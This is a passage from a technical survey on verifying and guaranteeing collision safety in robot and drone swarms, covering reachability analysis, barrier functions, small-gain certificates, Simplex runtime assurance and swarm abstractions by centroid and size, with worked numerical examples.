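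When several automata are composed, the state of the combined model consists of the current mode and variable values of every automaton. Time passes at the same rate for every agent, and switches with a shared label happen together. No algorithm can decide for every hybrid automaton whether it can reach an unsafe state, so tools compute an over-approximation of the set of reachable states, usually up to a limit on time or on the number of switches.

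*Distributed Autonomous Systems* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2017) presents 12 test problems for verification tools, in which two to ten robots drive to their destinations in formation. Each robot has four continuous variables, so ten robots have 40. A robot's acceleration depends on the positions and speeds of the neighbours it receives messages from. To be safe, every two robots must stay a minimum distance apart. Tran and colleagues verified that the robots in the two-robot version always stay more than 0.5 apart, and offered the larger versions as challenges.

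The swarm in *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* is simpler, and its robots have no positions. Each robot has a clock that rises from 0 to 1. When the clock reaches 1, the robot flashes its light and resets the clock to 0, and all other robots multiply their clocks by a fixed factor, such as 1.3. A clock pushed past 1 also resets to 0, which synchronises that robot with the one that flashed. The goal is for all robots to end up flashing together, as some fireflies do.

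The size of the combined model depended heavily on how the team modelled the robots. In the most direct version, after a flash the robots adjust their clocks one after another, and the product of eight robots has 255 modes and 58,728 transitions. Letting them adjust together cuts this to nine modes and 1,032 transitions without changing the behaviour. Even so, building the whole product in advance worked for at most seven robots, and only for 20 switches, too few to show that the robots synchronise.

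The team then computed each robot's clock separately and built only the parts of the product that the swarm reached. This is faster but loses the relation between clocks. For example, if one clock starts at 0 and another at ½, the first must be at ½ when the second reaches 1. If the program has stored only the range of values each clock takes on the way, it can determine only that the first is between 0 and ½. Storing the time along with each value restores the relation.

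With these changes, the program showed synchronisation for up to 280 robots in under four minutes. But in those runs every clock started at one exact value. There is then hardly any choice left in the model, so the result covers little more than a single simulation run. When each clock could start anywhere in a small interval, between 1% and 3% of the full range, the outcome was very different:

| Robots | Exact starting values | Starting intervals |
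|---|---|---|
| 1 | not the difficulty | all settings finished |
| 2 | not the difficulty | all settings finished |
| 3 | not the difficulty | no setting finished within 60 seconds |
| up to 280 | finished in up to 232 seconds | not attempted |

The table combines nine settings, each run with two search orders. With intervals, it is uncertain which robot flashes first and which clocks a flash pushes past 1, so the search has to follow every possibility. The three-robot searches had explored between 7,000 and 14,000 branches when they reached the one-minute limit. That limit is short, but most of the two-robot searches finished in less than a second.

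### Reusing one agent's reachable set

Symmetry helps in continuous space too. An aircraft flying to a waypoint behaves in the same way wherever the waypoint is, as long as its position and heading relative to the waypoint are the same. Sibai, Mokhlesi and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Agent Safety Verification using Symmetry Transformations*, use this to avoid computing similar reachable sets again and again. Let K be a set of starting states, p the waypoints, γ a shift and rotation of the aircraft's state, and ρ the same movement applied to the waypoints. If γ and ρ turn every possible flight into another possible flight, then

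Reach(γ(K), ρ(p)) = γ(Reach(K, p))

An over-approximation is still an over-approximation after γ moves it, so the reused set is as sound as the original. Their program changes coordinates so that the next waypoint is at the origin and the line from the previous waypoint lies along one axis. It then checks whether it has already computed a reachable set for that situation. If it has, it moves the stored set back to the aircraft's actual position. The same method works for obstacles, so a safe result for a building beside one flight path also covers every other path with a building in the same relative position.

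With three aircraft, the program could reuse about a quarter of the 2,052 sets it needed, and the computing time fell from 15.5 to 10.6 minutes. In a simpler linear model it reused three quarters, and the largest saving in any test was 66%. For a single agent with few repetitions, the lookups could take more time than they saved.

These aircraft do not react to one another, so the program can compute each one's reachable set separately, in four dimensions, and then check whether two sets overlap at the same time. It never has to handle the combined 12-dimensional state space of three aircraft. If one aircraft swerved to avoid another, its flight would depend on more than its own state and waypoints, and its stored set would no longer be valid.

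*SceneChecker* (2020) applies the same idea to the automaton itself. It merges modes whose motion is symmetric and splits them again when the merged model is too coarse. In some scenarios it finished in as little as 12 minutes, while the reachability tool it builds on ran for more than two hours without a result.

### Seven cars on a laptop

Verse handles agents that do react to one another. Li and colleagues describe each agent's decisions in Python, along with a map and the sensors, and a compiler turns the scenario into one hybrid automaton. Verse expands only the combinations of modes that the agents reach. For seven cars on a five-lane road, it explored 37 combinations in 90 seconds on a laptop.

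A scenario with three drones shows why the agents have to be in one model. Two drones follow their tracks, and the third keeps its distance from them. One way it does this is to descend, which takes it into a forbidden region.

Verse gains speed by enclosing the reachable states in boxes, which do not record how one variable depends on another. The boxes can grow quickly. In a standard gearbox test, the final set was about 1,900 times as wide as the starting set, compared with 18 and 2 times for two other tools. Wider boxes also satisfy more guards, which adds work. With three cars on a road network, one method of computing the sets took 41 seconds and led to 7 combinations of modes, while another took 33 minutes and led to 49. The method behind the seven-car result fits its bounds to sampled trajectories, so the guarantee also depends on the quality of the fit.

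The cars influence one another only when they switch modes, and between switches each car's motion depends only on its own state. The robots of Tran and colleagues steer continuously by their neighbours' positions, so they do not fit this pattern unless every reading of a neighbour's position becomes a switch. Li and colleagues measured how such frequent switching affects the reachable set of a single simple controller that reads its sensor 100 times a second. Within one second, the set grew to 105 times its starting width when they treated each reading as a switch, but to only 1.2 times when they kept the readings inside one mode.

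## Can guarantees for single agents and pairs be combined into one for the swarm?

Composed models of moving robots often become unmanageable with only a handful of agents, but two drones are simple enough to analyse by hand. If results about pairs could be combined into a result about the whole swarm, the swarm's size would matter much less. This is difficult because a drone with several neighbours may have to do something different for each of them at once.

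### Barrier functions

A barrier function h assigns a number to each joint state and is negative whenever the state breaks a safety constraint. It is an abstraction map that reduces the whole swarm to one number. To keep that number from going below zero, the controllers must choose commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −a(h)

Here a is a strictly increasing function with a(0) = 0, such as a(h) = 2h. When h is large, it may fall quickly, but the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero as h approaches zero. When h is negative, it has to rise.

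To see why h stays non-negative, suppose it starts at zero or above but is negative at some later time t₁. Since h changes continuously, there is a last moment t₀ before t₁ at which h is zero, and h is negative between t₀ and t₁. During that time a(h) is negative too, so dh/dt is positive and h rises from zero. That would make h positive at t₁, which contradicts the assumption. For a(h) = 2h, we also have h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−2t).

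This proof does not require computing the reachable set. The inequality serves as the step condition, and the same idea applies to functions of a swarm's density.

The states with h ≥ 0 form the safe set, which usually has to be smaller than the allowed set. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car is still in the allowed set because it has not hit the wall, but it is not in the safe set because it cannot brake in time. A useful barrier for drones therefore depends on their speeds as well as their distances.

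### One barrier for each pair

Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, derive such a barrier for robots that move in a plane and control their own acceleration. Let d be the distance between two robots, w the speed at which they approach each other, D the minimum distance, and α₁ and α₂ their acceleration limits. If both brake as hard as they can, the gap shrinks by another w²/(2(α₁ + α₂)) before it stops shrinking. This must be at most d − D. Solving for w gives the barrier

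h₁₂ = √(2(α₁ + α₂)(d − D)) − w

Suppose each robot can accelerate at 2 m/s² in any direction and the minimum distance is 2 metres. At a distance of 10 metres the square root is 8, so the pair is in its safe set if the robots approach each other at no more than 8 m/s.

Wang and colleagues use a(h) = γh³, where γ is a positive constant. The barrier condition for a pair is then a linear inequality in the two robots' accelerations. At every time step, a program looks for the accelerations that satisfy every pair's inequality and are closest to those the ordinary controllers output. As long as no collision threatens, the robots follow their ordinary controllers exactly.

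A swarm of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten agents, 4,950 for a hundred and 19,900 for two hundred. Most pairs can be ignored at any given moment. Wang and colleagues proved that beyond a certain distance a pair satisfies its inequality whatever the two robots do. In the example, with a speed limit of 5 m/s and γ = 1, this distance is 20 metres. Only a limited number of robots fit into a circle of that radius if they stay 2 metres apart, so the number of inequalities per robot stops growing with the swarm. The paper's formula underestimates how many fit, however. For a circle whose radius equals the minimum distance, it gives one neighbour, although six fit.

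A pair's inequality limits the sum of two terms, one for each robot's acceleration, and neither robot knows in advance what the other will do. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the limit between the robots in proportion to their maximum accelerations. A robot that can accelerate three times as hard as its neighbour gets three quarters of the limit. If both robots stay within their shares, the pair's inequality holds. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) describes three ways to divide the limit, which differ in what a robot must know about its neighbours.

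The division makes robots intervene earlier than a central controller would. In a simulation of 20 robots swapping places across a circle, no robots collided under either scheme, but they took longer when each decided for itself. However, computation time grows much more slowly with the number of robots when each computes only its own acceleration. Going from 20 robots to 100 raised the time per step from 12 to 238 milliseconds for a central program, but only from 6 to 8 milliseconds for each robot computing its own.

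Real robots have used pairwise barriers too. Ten small robots swapped positions in *The Robotarium* (2016), a testbed that researchers can use remotely. *Safe Certificate-Based Maneuvers for Teams of Quadrotors Using Differential Flatness* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2017) reports experiments with five quadrotors.

### When every pair is safe but the swarm is not

Three of the example robots are in a line, each 2.5 metres from the next. The middle one stands still, and the outer two drive towards it at 2 m/s. For each neighbouring pair, h = √(8 × 0.5) − 2 = 0, which still counts as safe. The outer two are 5 metres apart and approach each other at 4 m/s, so their h is √(8 × 3) − 4, or about 0.9.

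All three pairs are in their safe sets, yet a violation is unavoidable. Each neighbouring pair can stay at least 2 metres apart only if both robots accelerate away from each other as hard as they can, so the middle robot would have to accelerate at 2 m/s² both left and right at once. Swerving would not widen the gaps quickly enough, and 0.3 seconds later at least one gap is below 2 metres.

Pairwise barriers do not automatically combine into a guarantee for the whole swarm. Wang and colleagues prove that the swarm is safe if the robots' accelerations satisfy all the inequalities at all times, but they point out that the set of such accelerations may become empty as the swarm grows.

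Their remedy is a stricter barrier that always leaves the robots braking as a safe fallback. Each robot gets a disc whose diameter is the straight path it needs to brake to a standstill from its current speed. The new barrier is non-negative if the discs of two robots are at least the minimum distance apart. When a robot's program finds no acceleration that satisfies all the inequalities, the robot brakes as hard as it can until it stops. As its remaining braking path shortens, its disc shrinks inside the old one, so braking never brings the disc closer to another robot's disc.

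This guarantee does combine into one for the swarm, because braking protects a robot's distance to all its neighbours at once. The stricter barrier also excludes the line of three robots, since the outer two need a metre to stop and have only half a metre. However, the safety program intervenes more under the stricter barrier. When two simulated robots met, it overrode their ordinary controllers for 5.4 seconds, compared with 4.5 under the original barrier. Robots that all stop and never move again are also safe, so Wang and colleagues needed a separate method to detect and resolve deadlocks.

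### Folding 19,900 barriers into one

All pairwise constraints hold if the smallest of the pairwise barriers is non-negative. That minimum would be a natural barrier for the whole swarm, but it has a kink wherever a different pair becomes the most critical, and there its derivative does not exist. The usual replacement for M barriers is the smooth minimum

H = −(1/k) ln(e^(−kh₁) + e^(−kh₂) + … + e^(−kh_M))

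where k is a positive number that sets how closely H follows the true minimum. *Composition of Control Barrier Functions With Differing Relative Degrees* (2023) states two bounds on H, and both have short proofs. Let m be the smallest of the M values.

- One term of the sum equals e^(−km) and the others are positive, so the sum is at least e^(−km). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −1/k reverses the inequality and gives H ≤ m.
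- No term is larger than e^(−km), so the sum is at most M·e^(−km). The same operation gives H ≥ m − ln(M)/k.

The first bound guarantees that every pair is in its safe set whenever H is non-negative. The second bound limits how many safe states H excludes, because H can be negative only if some pair's barrier is below ln(M)/k.

200 agents form M = 19,900 pairs, so ln(M) is about 9.9. If h for each pair is its distance minus the minimum distance, in metres, then H is at most 0.99 metres below the true minimum with k = 10 per metre, and at most 0.1 metres below it with k = 100. For ten agents, which form 45 pairs, the bound with k = 10 is 0.38 metres. Going from 10 to 200 agents therefore multiplies the number of pairs by 442 but the bound by only 2.6.

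The actual gap is even smaller, because it reaches the bound only if all M barriers are equal, and at most four drones can all be equally far from one another in three-dimensional space. If 200 drones hover in a 10 by 20 grid with 5 metres between neighbours, 370 pairs share the smallest distance and the rest contribute almost nothing to the sum. With k = 10, the gap is ln(370)/10, or about 0.59 metres.

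A larger k narrows the gap, but *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), which combines learned barriers in this way, notes that a large k brings back the abrupt changes that the smooth minimum should remove. *Control Barrier Corridors* (2026) shows that a small k leads to an inaccurate assessment of whether a robot's position is safe.

The smooth minimum does not solve the problem of the three robots in a line. The rate of change of H is a weighted average of the rates of the individual barriers, with most of the weight on the smallest barrier. Suppose the robots are slightly further apart, so that H is zero, and k is large. The two neighbouring pairs then have equal weight, and any acceleration of the middle robot helps one pair as much as it harms the other. H falls below zero even if the outer robots brake as hard as they can. Before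 relying on H, a designer still has to show that suitable accelerations exist wherever H is non-negative. The condition on H also involves the accelerations of all 200 agents, so they need a central computer or a way to divide the condition among themselves.

Some limits apply to how many agents satisfy a condition instead of to pairs. *Control Barrier Functions for Counting Tasks in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) builds a smooth barrier for the requirement that at least m agents do so. If each agent has its own barrier, the requirement holds exactly when the m-th largest barrier value is non-negative. This value is the sum of the m largest values minus the sum of the m − 1 largest. Each sum is the largest total over all subteams of that size, and a similar logarithm can smooth this maximum.

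For example, at most two of ten drones are in a zone if at least eight are outside it. The formula then sums over 45 subteams of eight and 120 of seven. For 200 drones and m = 100, there are about 9 × 10⁵⁸ subteams of a hundred. A program can still compute the sum in about 20,000 steps by adding one drone at a time, because the exponential of a subteam's total is a product of one factor per drone.

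### Local certificates and the small-gain condition

Drones in formation influence one another continuously, and an error by one can spread through the rest. A compositional certificate accounts for this by giving each agent a local certificate that bounds how strongly its neighbours' errors affect it. If these bounds satisfy a certain condition, the local certificates combine into a guarantee for the whole network.

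Suppose every drone has an assigned place in a moving formation, and its error is its distance from that place. Analysing one drone and its controller might give the following local certificate: if neither the drone nor any of its neighbours has an error above E now, the drone's error one step later is at most

gE + c

The gain g describes the influence of existing errors, and c covers wind and sensor noise during the step. If g is less than 1, setting E = c/(1 − g) makes gE + c equal to E. If all drones start with errors of at most E, their errors remain at most E after one step and, by induction, after every later step.

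With g = 0.8 and c = 0.1 metres, E is 0.5 metres. If the assigned places are at least 5 metres apart, any two drones stay at least 4 metres apart. Showing this takes one check per drone, or a single check if all drones and their surroundings are alike. The 19,900 pairs need no separate analysis. The argument does not depend on the number of drones, so it also covers an infinite formation.

The requirement that g be less than 1 is the simplest small-gain condition. Without it, the swarm can lose its formation even if all the local certificates hold. Suppose each drone follows the one in front and amplifies its error by a factor of 1.1. Each drone's error is bounded as long as the error of the drone in front is bounded, but an error of 0.1 metres at the front can grow to nearly 12 metres fifty drones back.

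An individual gain may exceed 1 if the other gains in the loop are small enough to compensate. If, apart from outside disturbances, A's error is at most twice B's and B's is at most 0.4 times A's, an error shrinks to at most 0.8 of its size each time it goes round the loop. In a finite network where each agent's error depends on the worst of its neighbours' errors, it is enough for the product of the gains round every loop to be below 1.

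This loop condition is too weak for infinite networks. An endless line of drones that each follow the one in front contains no loops, yet with a gain of 1.1 the errors grow without limit. The guarantee needs bounds that hold uniformly across the network, such as the same g below 1 and the same c for every agent. Those bounds also have to cover failures, because a drone that stops receiving its neighbours' positions may respond very differently from the drone described in the certificate.

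### Combining reachable sets

Another way to combine local results is to compute a reachable set for each agent. Let Rᵢ(t) contain every local state that agent i can be in at time t. Then the product R₁(t) × R₂(t) × … × Rₙ(t) contains every joint state that the swarm can be in at that time. This holds because, in any behaviour of the swarm, each agent's part is something that agent can do. Each agent's local state at time t is therefore in its Rᵢ(t), so the joint state is in the product.

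The agents can depend on one another, but the argument requires each agent's model to include everything the agent might do around the others, such as swerving to avoid them or obeying a message.

The product can also contain joint states that never occur. Suppose a gust can push two drones up to 2 metres sideways, always both by the same amount in the same direction. The distance between them stays the same, but the product includes states in which one has moved 2 metres left and the other 2 metres right. For drones 3 metres apart, this causes a false alarm.

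In *Real-Time Verification for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022), drones exchange such sets during flight, much as the outdoor drones exchange their boxes. Each set covers the next two seconds, and a drone that receives one compares it with its own to find the smallest possible distance between the two drones. Both sets must cover the same period, so the drone shortens a set's period of validity by the possible error of the two clocks. To check a constraint on the whole swarm, a drone must wait until it has every drone's set, and the result is valid only until the first set expires.

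The soundness proof in that paper assumes that the computed set contains every state the drone can reach in those two seconds. But the program computes the set from the drone's current pitch and roll, and the controller chooses new angles every 0.2 seconds. After the controller changes the angles, the proof no longer covers the rest of the two seconds. In tests with eight simulated quadcopters, messages took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average, and the complete check took less than 30 milliseconds. From these times, Tran and colleagues estimated that the method could handle at most 64 to 168 drones.

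### Eight drones outdoors

Phillips and colleagues adapted this method for their outdoor swarm. Each drone carried a low-power radio and a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer. The team recorded 140 flights by individual drones, including six flights with all eight in the air.

A method called face-lifting computes the boxes. It starts with a box around the drone's estimated position and velocity, wide enough to cover the GPS error, and pushes each face outwards to cover the drone's predicted movement during one time step. Repeating this for the full four seconds gives a series of boxes, and the drone broadcasts one large box that encloses them all. The first attempt uses a single four-second step, which is fast but inaccurate. If computing time is left, the program halves the step and starts again.

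At first, the program began a new round whenever any time remained, even if the round would take longer than that. The computation then took up to 16 milliseconds instead of the planned five. For the second phase of flights, the team had the program predict how long the next round would take. The longest times on any drone were:

| Task | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| compute the box | 16 ms | 5.3 ms |
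| encode it | 0.016 ms | 0.008 ms |
| broadcast it | 970 ms | 2,772 ms |
| decode a received box | 0.13 ms | 0.07 ms |
| check for overlap | 0.012 ms | 0.71 ms |

The drones sent a new box every half second. Phillips and colleagues calculated that each computer could process boxes from a swarm of up to 3,968 drones in that time. With the longest times from the second phase, their formula gives only about 630. The radio network would fail with far fewer drones than either number, as they acknowledge, since it already lost about 40% of the messages among eight drones.

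To allow for losses, they aimed for five broadcasts before a possible collision. If losses are independent, at least one of five messages arrives with a probability of 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. Five broadcasts span four sending periods, and the last one needs time to arrive, so the sending period can be at most (T − τ)/4, where T is the four-second horizon and τ is the message delay. The paper has a plus sign instead of the minus, which does not follow from its preceding equation and permits periods that are too long. The half-second period is short enough for a typical delay of 0.5 seconds. But with the longest delay of almost 2.8 seconds, only three broadcasts can arrive in time, and the probability drops to 94%.

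A guarantee that holds with 99% probability for each link holds with a lower probability for the whole swarm. Eight drones have 56 one-way links. If the links lose messages independently, there is a 44% chance that at least one of them loses five messages in a row. Only some of those links matter in a particular near-collision, but a small risk for each pair adds up quickly as the swarm grows.

A more basic problem for the guarantee is that the first-order motion model only extrapolates a drone's current motion. If two drones hover 20 metres apart, with allowances of 1.5 metres for position and 1.5 m/s for velocity, each box extends 7.5 metres from its drone. The boxes are 5 metres apart, so the method classifies the drones as safe from each other for four seconds. But if both then receive a command to fly to the same point and accelerate towards it at 3 m/s², they collide after 2.6 seconds.

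In practice, the next round of boxes would probably prevent this. Half a second later, both drones are moving at 1.5 m/s, and their new boxes overlap. If the messages arrive promptly, the drones have plenty of room to stop. Phillips and colleagues report that the drones detected all 140 deliberately forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds before impact. These flights are good evidence that frequent checking works, but they do not make the four-second guarantee sound.

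A sound box would have to cover every command that a drone might receive. If the drones can accelerate at 3 m/s² up to their top speed of 10 m/s, a hovering drone can travel about 23 metres in four seconds. With the GPS allowance, two hovering drones would have to be about 50 metres apart to avoid a false alarm. The whole test mission took place on 7,800 square metres, the area of a square with 88-metre sides. A shorter horizon would give smaller boxes, but slow messages would then expire before they arrived. Alternatively, each drone could keep to its broadcast plan until it had announced a new one, but the others would still have to receive the announcement.

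### Switching to a verified controller

When the outdoor drones detect a possible collision, they stop following their mission and brake. The Simplex architecture generalizes this idea. An unverified advanced controller normally controls the system, and a decision module switches to a simpler, verified baseline controller when safety is at risk.

Mehmood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, give every agent its own copy of this arrangement. Before each time step, an agent's decision module checks whether any barrier could become negative during the step if the agent's neighbours acted in the worst possible way. If so, the agent switches to the baseline controller, which is designed to raise all the agent's barriers as fast as possible, with priority to those closest to zero. This controller also satisfies the agent's half of each pairwise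 inequality. The agent switches back when several further steps look safe.

In 100 simulated runs with 15 agents, a standard flocking algorithm repeatedly brought agents closer together than the minimum distance. With distributed Simplex, this never happened, and agents spent only 3.4% of the time under baseline control.

The safety theorem has the same weak point as the pairwise barriers, because it holds only if the baseline controller can always find a suitable acceleration. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues stated the theorem without this requirement in 2020 and added it in their 2022 paper of the same title. In the 2022 simulations with 30 agents, agents collided in 27 of 100 runs because no suitable acceleration existed, although none existed in only 0.02% of the states under baseline control.

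Mehmood and colleagues then made agents switch earlier, as soon as their range of permitted accelerations became too small. With a moderate threshold, one run in 100 had a collision, and with a stricter one none did. Agents then spent 9.4% of the time under baseline control instead of 4.8%. This result is experimental, because the theorem still assumes that a suitable acceleration exists. The switching test also doesn't account for the error in its estimate of how the barriers will change, which the team left for future work.

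In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues avoid the empty range of accelerations by always keeping a plan in reserve, a sequence of commands for the whole swarm that the decision module has already found to be safe indefinitely. For aircraft, which cannot stop in the air, the plan might end with all of them flying in non-intersecting circles. At each step, the baseline controller proposes a new plan that begins with the advanced controller's next command. The decision module adopts the new plan only if it passes the same safety check. Otherwise, the swarm carries out the next command of the old plan.

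By induction, the swarm always has a safe plan if it starts with one, even if both controllers are faulty. In a simulation of 15 aircraft crossing a circle, the unverified neural network controllers caused a collision when used without the decision module. With the module, all the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart. The module has to predict the joint state of all the aircraft, but only along one plan at a time. If their motion is fully predictable, the module runs a single simulation and checks 105 distances at each step. With wind or other uncertainty, it has to compute reachable sets along the plan instead, and if it runs out of time, the swarm continues with the old plan.

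## Can the swarm's position and shape stand in for its members?

*Abstraction and Control for Groups of Robots* (Belta and Kumar, 2004) describes a swarm by its centroid, its orientation and its spread along two perpendicular axes. Belta and Kumar also design the robots' controllers to fit this description, which makes these few numbers far more informative than they would be if the robots moved freely.

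Their abstraction map must not depend on which robot is which, and the size of its output must not grow with the number of robots. In the plane, the map yields five numbers: two coordinates for the centroid, one angle and two spreads. Belta describes a three-dimensional version that yields nine numbers.

The spreads limit where the robots can be. If s is the standard deviation of the N robots' positions along one axis, their squared distances from the centroid along that axis add up to (N − 1)s². No robot's squared distance can exceed this total, so every robot is within √(N − 1)·s of the centroid along that axis. The limits for the two axes give a rectangle that contains the whole swarm. But this rectangle grows with the number of robots, even if the spreads stay the same. For 100 robots, it has 10.7 times the area of the rectangle that just fits around the ellipse expected to contain 99%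 of a normally distributed swarm. For up to ten robots, the rectangle that contains the whole swarm is the smaller of the two. Belta and Kumar used it to steer ten simulated robots through a tunnel.

The ellipse can also bound the position of every robot. Under Belta and Kumar's controllers, the whole swarm undergoes a single affine transformation, a combination of shifting, rotating and stretching. The ellipse undergoes the same transformation, so no robot crosses its boundary. If a designer enlarges the ellipse at the start to contain every robot, it will contain them all for the whole run, whether or not their positions are normally distributed.

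### Correct aggregation

Kloetzer and Belta (2007), in *Temporal Logic Planning and Control of Robotic Swarms by Hierarchical Abstractions*, set out what a summary and the robots' controllers must satisfy together. Their robots are points in the plane that control their own velocities. A correct aggregation has three properties:

- Consistency: if two joint states have the same summary, their summaries stay equal at all later times.
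- Actuation: the robots can make the summary change in any direction.
- Detectability: the robots stand still exactly when the summary does.

Consistency means that the summary's rate of change depends only on the summary. If two joint states had the same summary but different rates of change, their summaries would separate at once. Conversely, if the rate is a function w of the summary a, both summaries satisfy da/dt = w(a) with the same starting value, so they remain equal as long as this equation has only one solution.

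This makes the reduced system a bisimulation quotient. Every movement of the swarm produces a movement of the summary, and from any joint state with summary a, the swarm can match any movement of the reduced system that starts at a.

However, a bisimulation carries over only requirements that the summary can express, and the summary cannot express a minimum distance between robots. Four robots at (±1, ±1) have their centroid at the origin and a root-mean-square distance of √2 from it. Two robots at (√2, 0) and two at (−√2, 0) have the same centroid and root-mean-square distance, but the robots in each pair have collided. Kloetzer and Belta rely on the robots' starting formation, and on a control law that preserves it, to exclude such states.

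### The control law

Their main example uses three numbers, the two coordinates of the centroid μ and the size σ:

μ = (1/N) Σ rᵢ

σ = √((1/N) Σ |rᵢ − μ|²)

Here rᵢ is the position of robot i. If uᵢ is its velocity, differentiating gives

dμ/dt = (1/N) Σ uᵢ

dσ/dt = (1/(Nσ)) Σ (rᵢ − μ) · uᵢ

Suppose the centroid should move with velocity v and the size should change at rate q. Many combinations of robot velocities achieve this. The one with the smallest sum of squared speeds is

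uᵢ = v + ((rᵢ − μ)/σ) q

It has the desired effect because the offsets rᵢ − μ add up to zero and their squared lengths add up to Nσ². It is the smallest because any extra velocities eᵢ that change neither μ nor σ satisfy Σ eᵢ = 0 and Σ (rᵢ − μ) · eᵢ = 0, and therefore Σ uᵢ · eᵢ = 0. Adding them thus increases the sum of squared speeds by Σ |eᵢ|².

Under this law, a robot's offset from the centroid changes at the rate (q/σ)(rᵢ − μ), while σ changes at the rate (q/σ)σ. Both grow or shrink by the same proportion, so their ratio is constant:

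rᵢ(t) = μ(t) + (σ(t)/σ(0)) (rᵢ(0) − μ(0))

If a swarm follows the law exactly, the whole configuration only translates and scales. The starting formation and three numbers then determine all 200 coordinates of a hundred robots, so the summary loses no information.

### Safety as conditions on three numbers

Every distance between two robots scales by the factor σ(t)/σ(0), so the closest pair at the start remains the closest and the farthest pair remains the farthest. Let these two starting distances be d⁰min and d⁰max. All distances stay between the required limits dmin and dmax if

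dmin σ(0)/d⁰min ≤ σ(t) ≤ dmax σ(0)/d⁰max

The lower limit prevents collisions between robots, and the upper one provides cohesion. For 200 robots, these two inequalities replace conditions on 19,900 pairs.

If the formation of four robots at (±1, ±1) shrinks to half its size, the robots move to (±0.5, ±0.5), and the smallest distance between them falls from 2 to 1. If they must stay at least 1.5 apart, σ can shrink only to three quarters of its starting value, or about 1.06.

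For obstacles, Kloetzer and Belta use the swarm's convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all robots. In the plane it is a polygon. If nₖ is the outward direction of edge k and cₖ is the edge's starting distance from the centroid, the hull at time t consists of all points x with

nₖ · (x − μ(t)) ≤ cₖ σ(t)/σ(0) for every edge k

The hull of the four robots is a square that extends σ/√2 from its centre in each coordinate direction. Suppose an obstacle fills the rectangle from x = 3 to 5 and y = −1 to 1. The square avoids it if at least one of these inequalities holds:

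- μₓ + σ/√2 < 3
- μₓ − σ/√2 > 5
- μᵧ + σ/√2 < −1
- μᵧ − σ/√2 > 1

All four are linear in μ and σ. For other polygons, a program takes the statement that every point of the hull is within the environment and outside all obstacles. It removes "every point" by quantifier elimination and returns linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or".

These conditions hold in continuous time, so a collision between two sampled states cannot be missed. Speed limits also carry over to the summary, because only the robots at the corners of the hull need to be checked.

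### A plan for 30 robots

The inequalities divide the three-dimensional space of summaries into regions. The finite model has a transition from one region to a neighbour if some controller drives every summary in the first region across the shared face into the second. A search similar to model checking then looks for a path that meets the requirement. The method produces new controllers that are safe by construction, rather than verifying existing ones.

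Kloetzer and Belta tested the method on 30 simulated robots in a rectangular environment with two obstacles. The robots started in a square with sides of length 2. Their centroid had to visit one region and then settle in another, where the swarm had to cover a larger area than at the start. The robots had to stay between 0.01 and 3.5 apart, and at least 0.03 apart until the centroid reached the first region. Based on the published figures, the closest robots started about 0.05 apart, and σ, initially 0.903, had to stay between about 0.18 and 1.12.

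The obstacle condition contained 19 different linear inequalities. The finite model had 744 abstract states and took about 60 seconds to build on a 2.66 GHz Pentium 4. Finding a run and generating the controllers took another 12 seconds. The shapes of the obstacles and of the starting formation affect these times, but the number of robots has almost no effect.

The guarantee depends on correct velocity bounds, and one of the published bounds is too high. In the case study, a robot's speed in each coordinate direction may be at most 2. Kloetzer and Belta, in *Hierarchical Abstractions for Robotic Swarms*, the 2006 conference version, allow the summary's σ to change at a rate of up to 2. At that rate, a robot at a corner of the square, which is 1 from the centroid in each direction, would have to move at 2/0.903, or about 2.2. The correct limit on σ's rate of change is about 1.8. The robots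 in the published simulation stayed within their speed limits anyway.

Kloetzer and Belta name three sources of conservatism, which can make the program miss a plan that exists:

- The entire hull must avoid every obstacle, although a pillar could safely pass between the robots.
- The hull can only move and scale. Four robots in a square that must stay 1.5 apart cannot pass through a tunnel 1.2 wide, although they could drive through in single file.
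- The search accepts a transition only if a controller works for the whole region, so it can reject a movement that would work from the swarm's actual summary.

None of these causes the program to accept an unsafe plan. The small summary also restricts which tasks a designer can specify. *Robotic Swarm Control from Spatio-Temporal Specifications* (2016), in which simulated robots form patterns such as a checkerboard, notes that complex patterns are hard to express through statistical moments like the mean and variance.

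### Staying in formation

Each robot needs to know μ and σ to compute its velocity. Kloetzer and Belta propose that a blimp or drone with a camera observe the swarm and broadcast these values. The message stays equally short however many robots there are, but the whole swarm depends on it. They also tried letting each robot use the centroid and size of its own neighbourhood instead. In preliminary simulations, this worked as well as using the broadcast values if the neighbourhoods overlapped enough, but they did not prove it.

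The safety argument assumes that every robot follows the control law exactly. If one of two robots that are 0.05 apart drifts towards the other at 0.01 per second, the gap shrinks to the permitted minimum of 0.01 in four seconds. The centroid and size of a large swarm hardly change, so the central computer would not detect the drift. The control law does not repair the formation either, because detectability excludes corrections that restore a robot's place without changing μ or σ.

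If a robot breaks down, Kloetzer and Belta suggest leaving it out when computing the swarm's centroid and size. The broken robot then becomes a stationary obstacle, possibly inside the hull of the remaining robots, and the original plan no longer guarantees that they avoid it.

The usual remedy for drift is to make each robot follow its own planned position and to bound its error. *Safe Affine Transformation-Based Guidance of a Large-Scale Multi-Quadcopter System (MQS)* (2021) does this for drones that each fit into a ball of radius ε and stay within δ of their planned positions. A simple version of the resulting condition follows from the triangle inequality. If all drones start at least d₀ apart and the affine transformation shrinks no distance by more than a factor λ, their planned positions stay at least λd₀ apart. Their actual positions stay at least λd₀ − 2δ apart, so the drones cannot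 touch if

λ > 2(δ + ε)/d₀

For drones with a radius of 0.25 metres, an error of up to 0.1 metres and a starting distance of 2 metres, λ must exceed 0.35. Belta and Kumar, whose robots are points, required only that the transformation be invertible, which keeps two robots from coinciding but still lets them come within a millimetre of each other.
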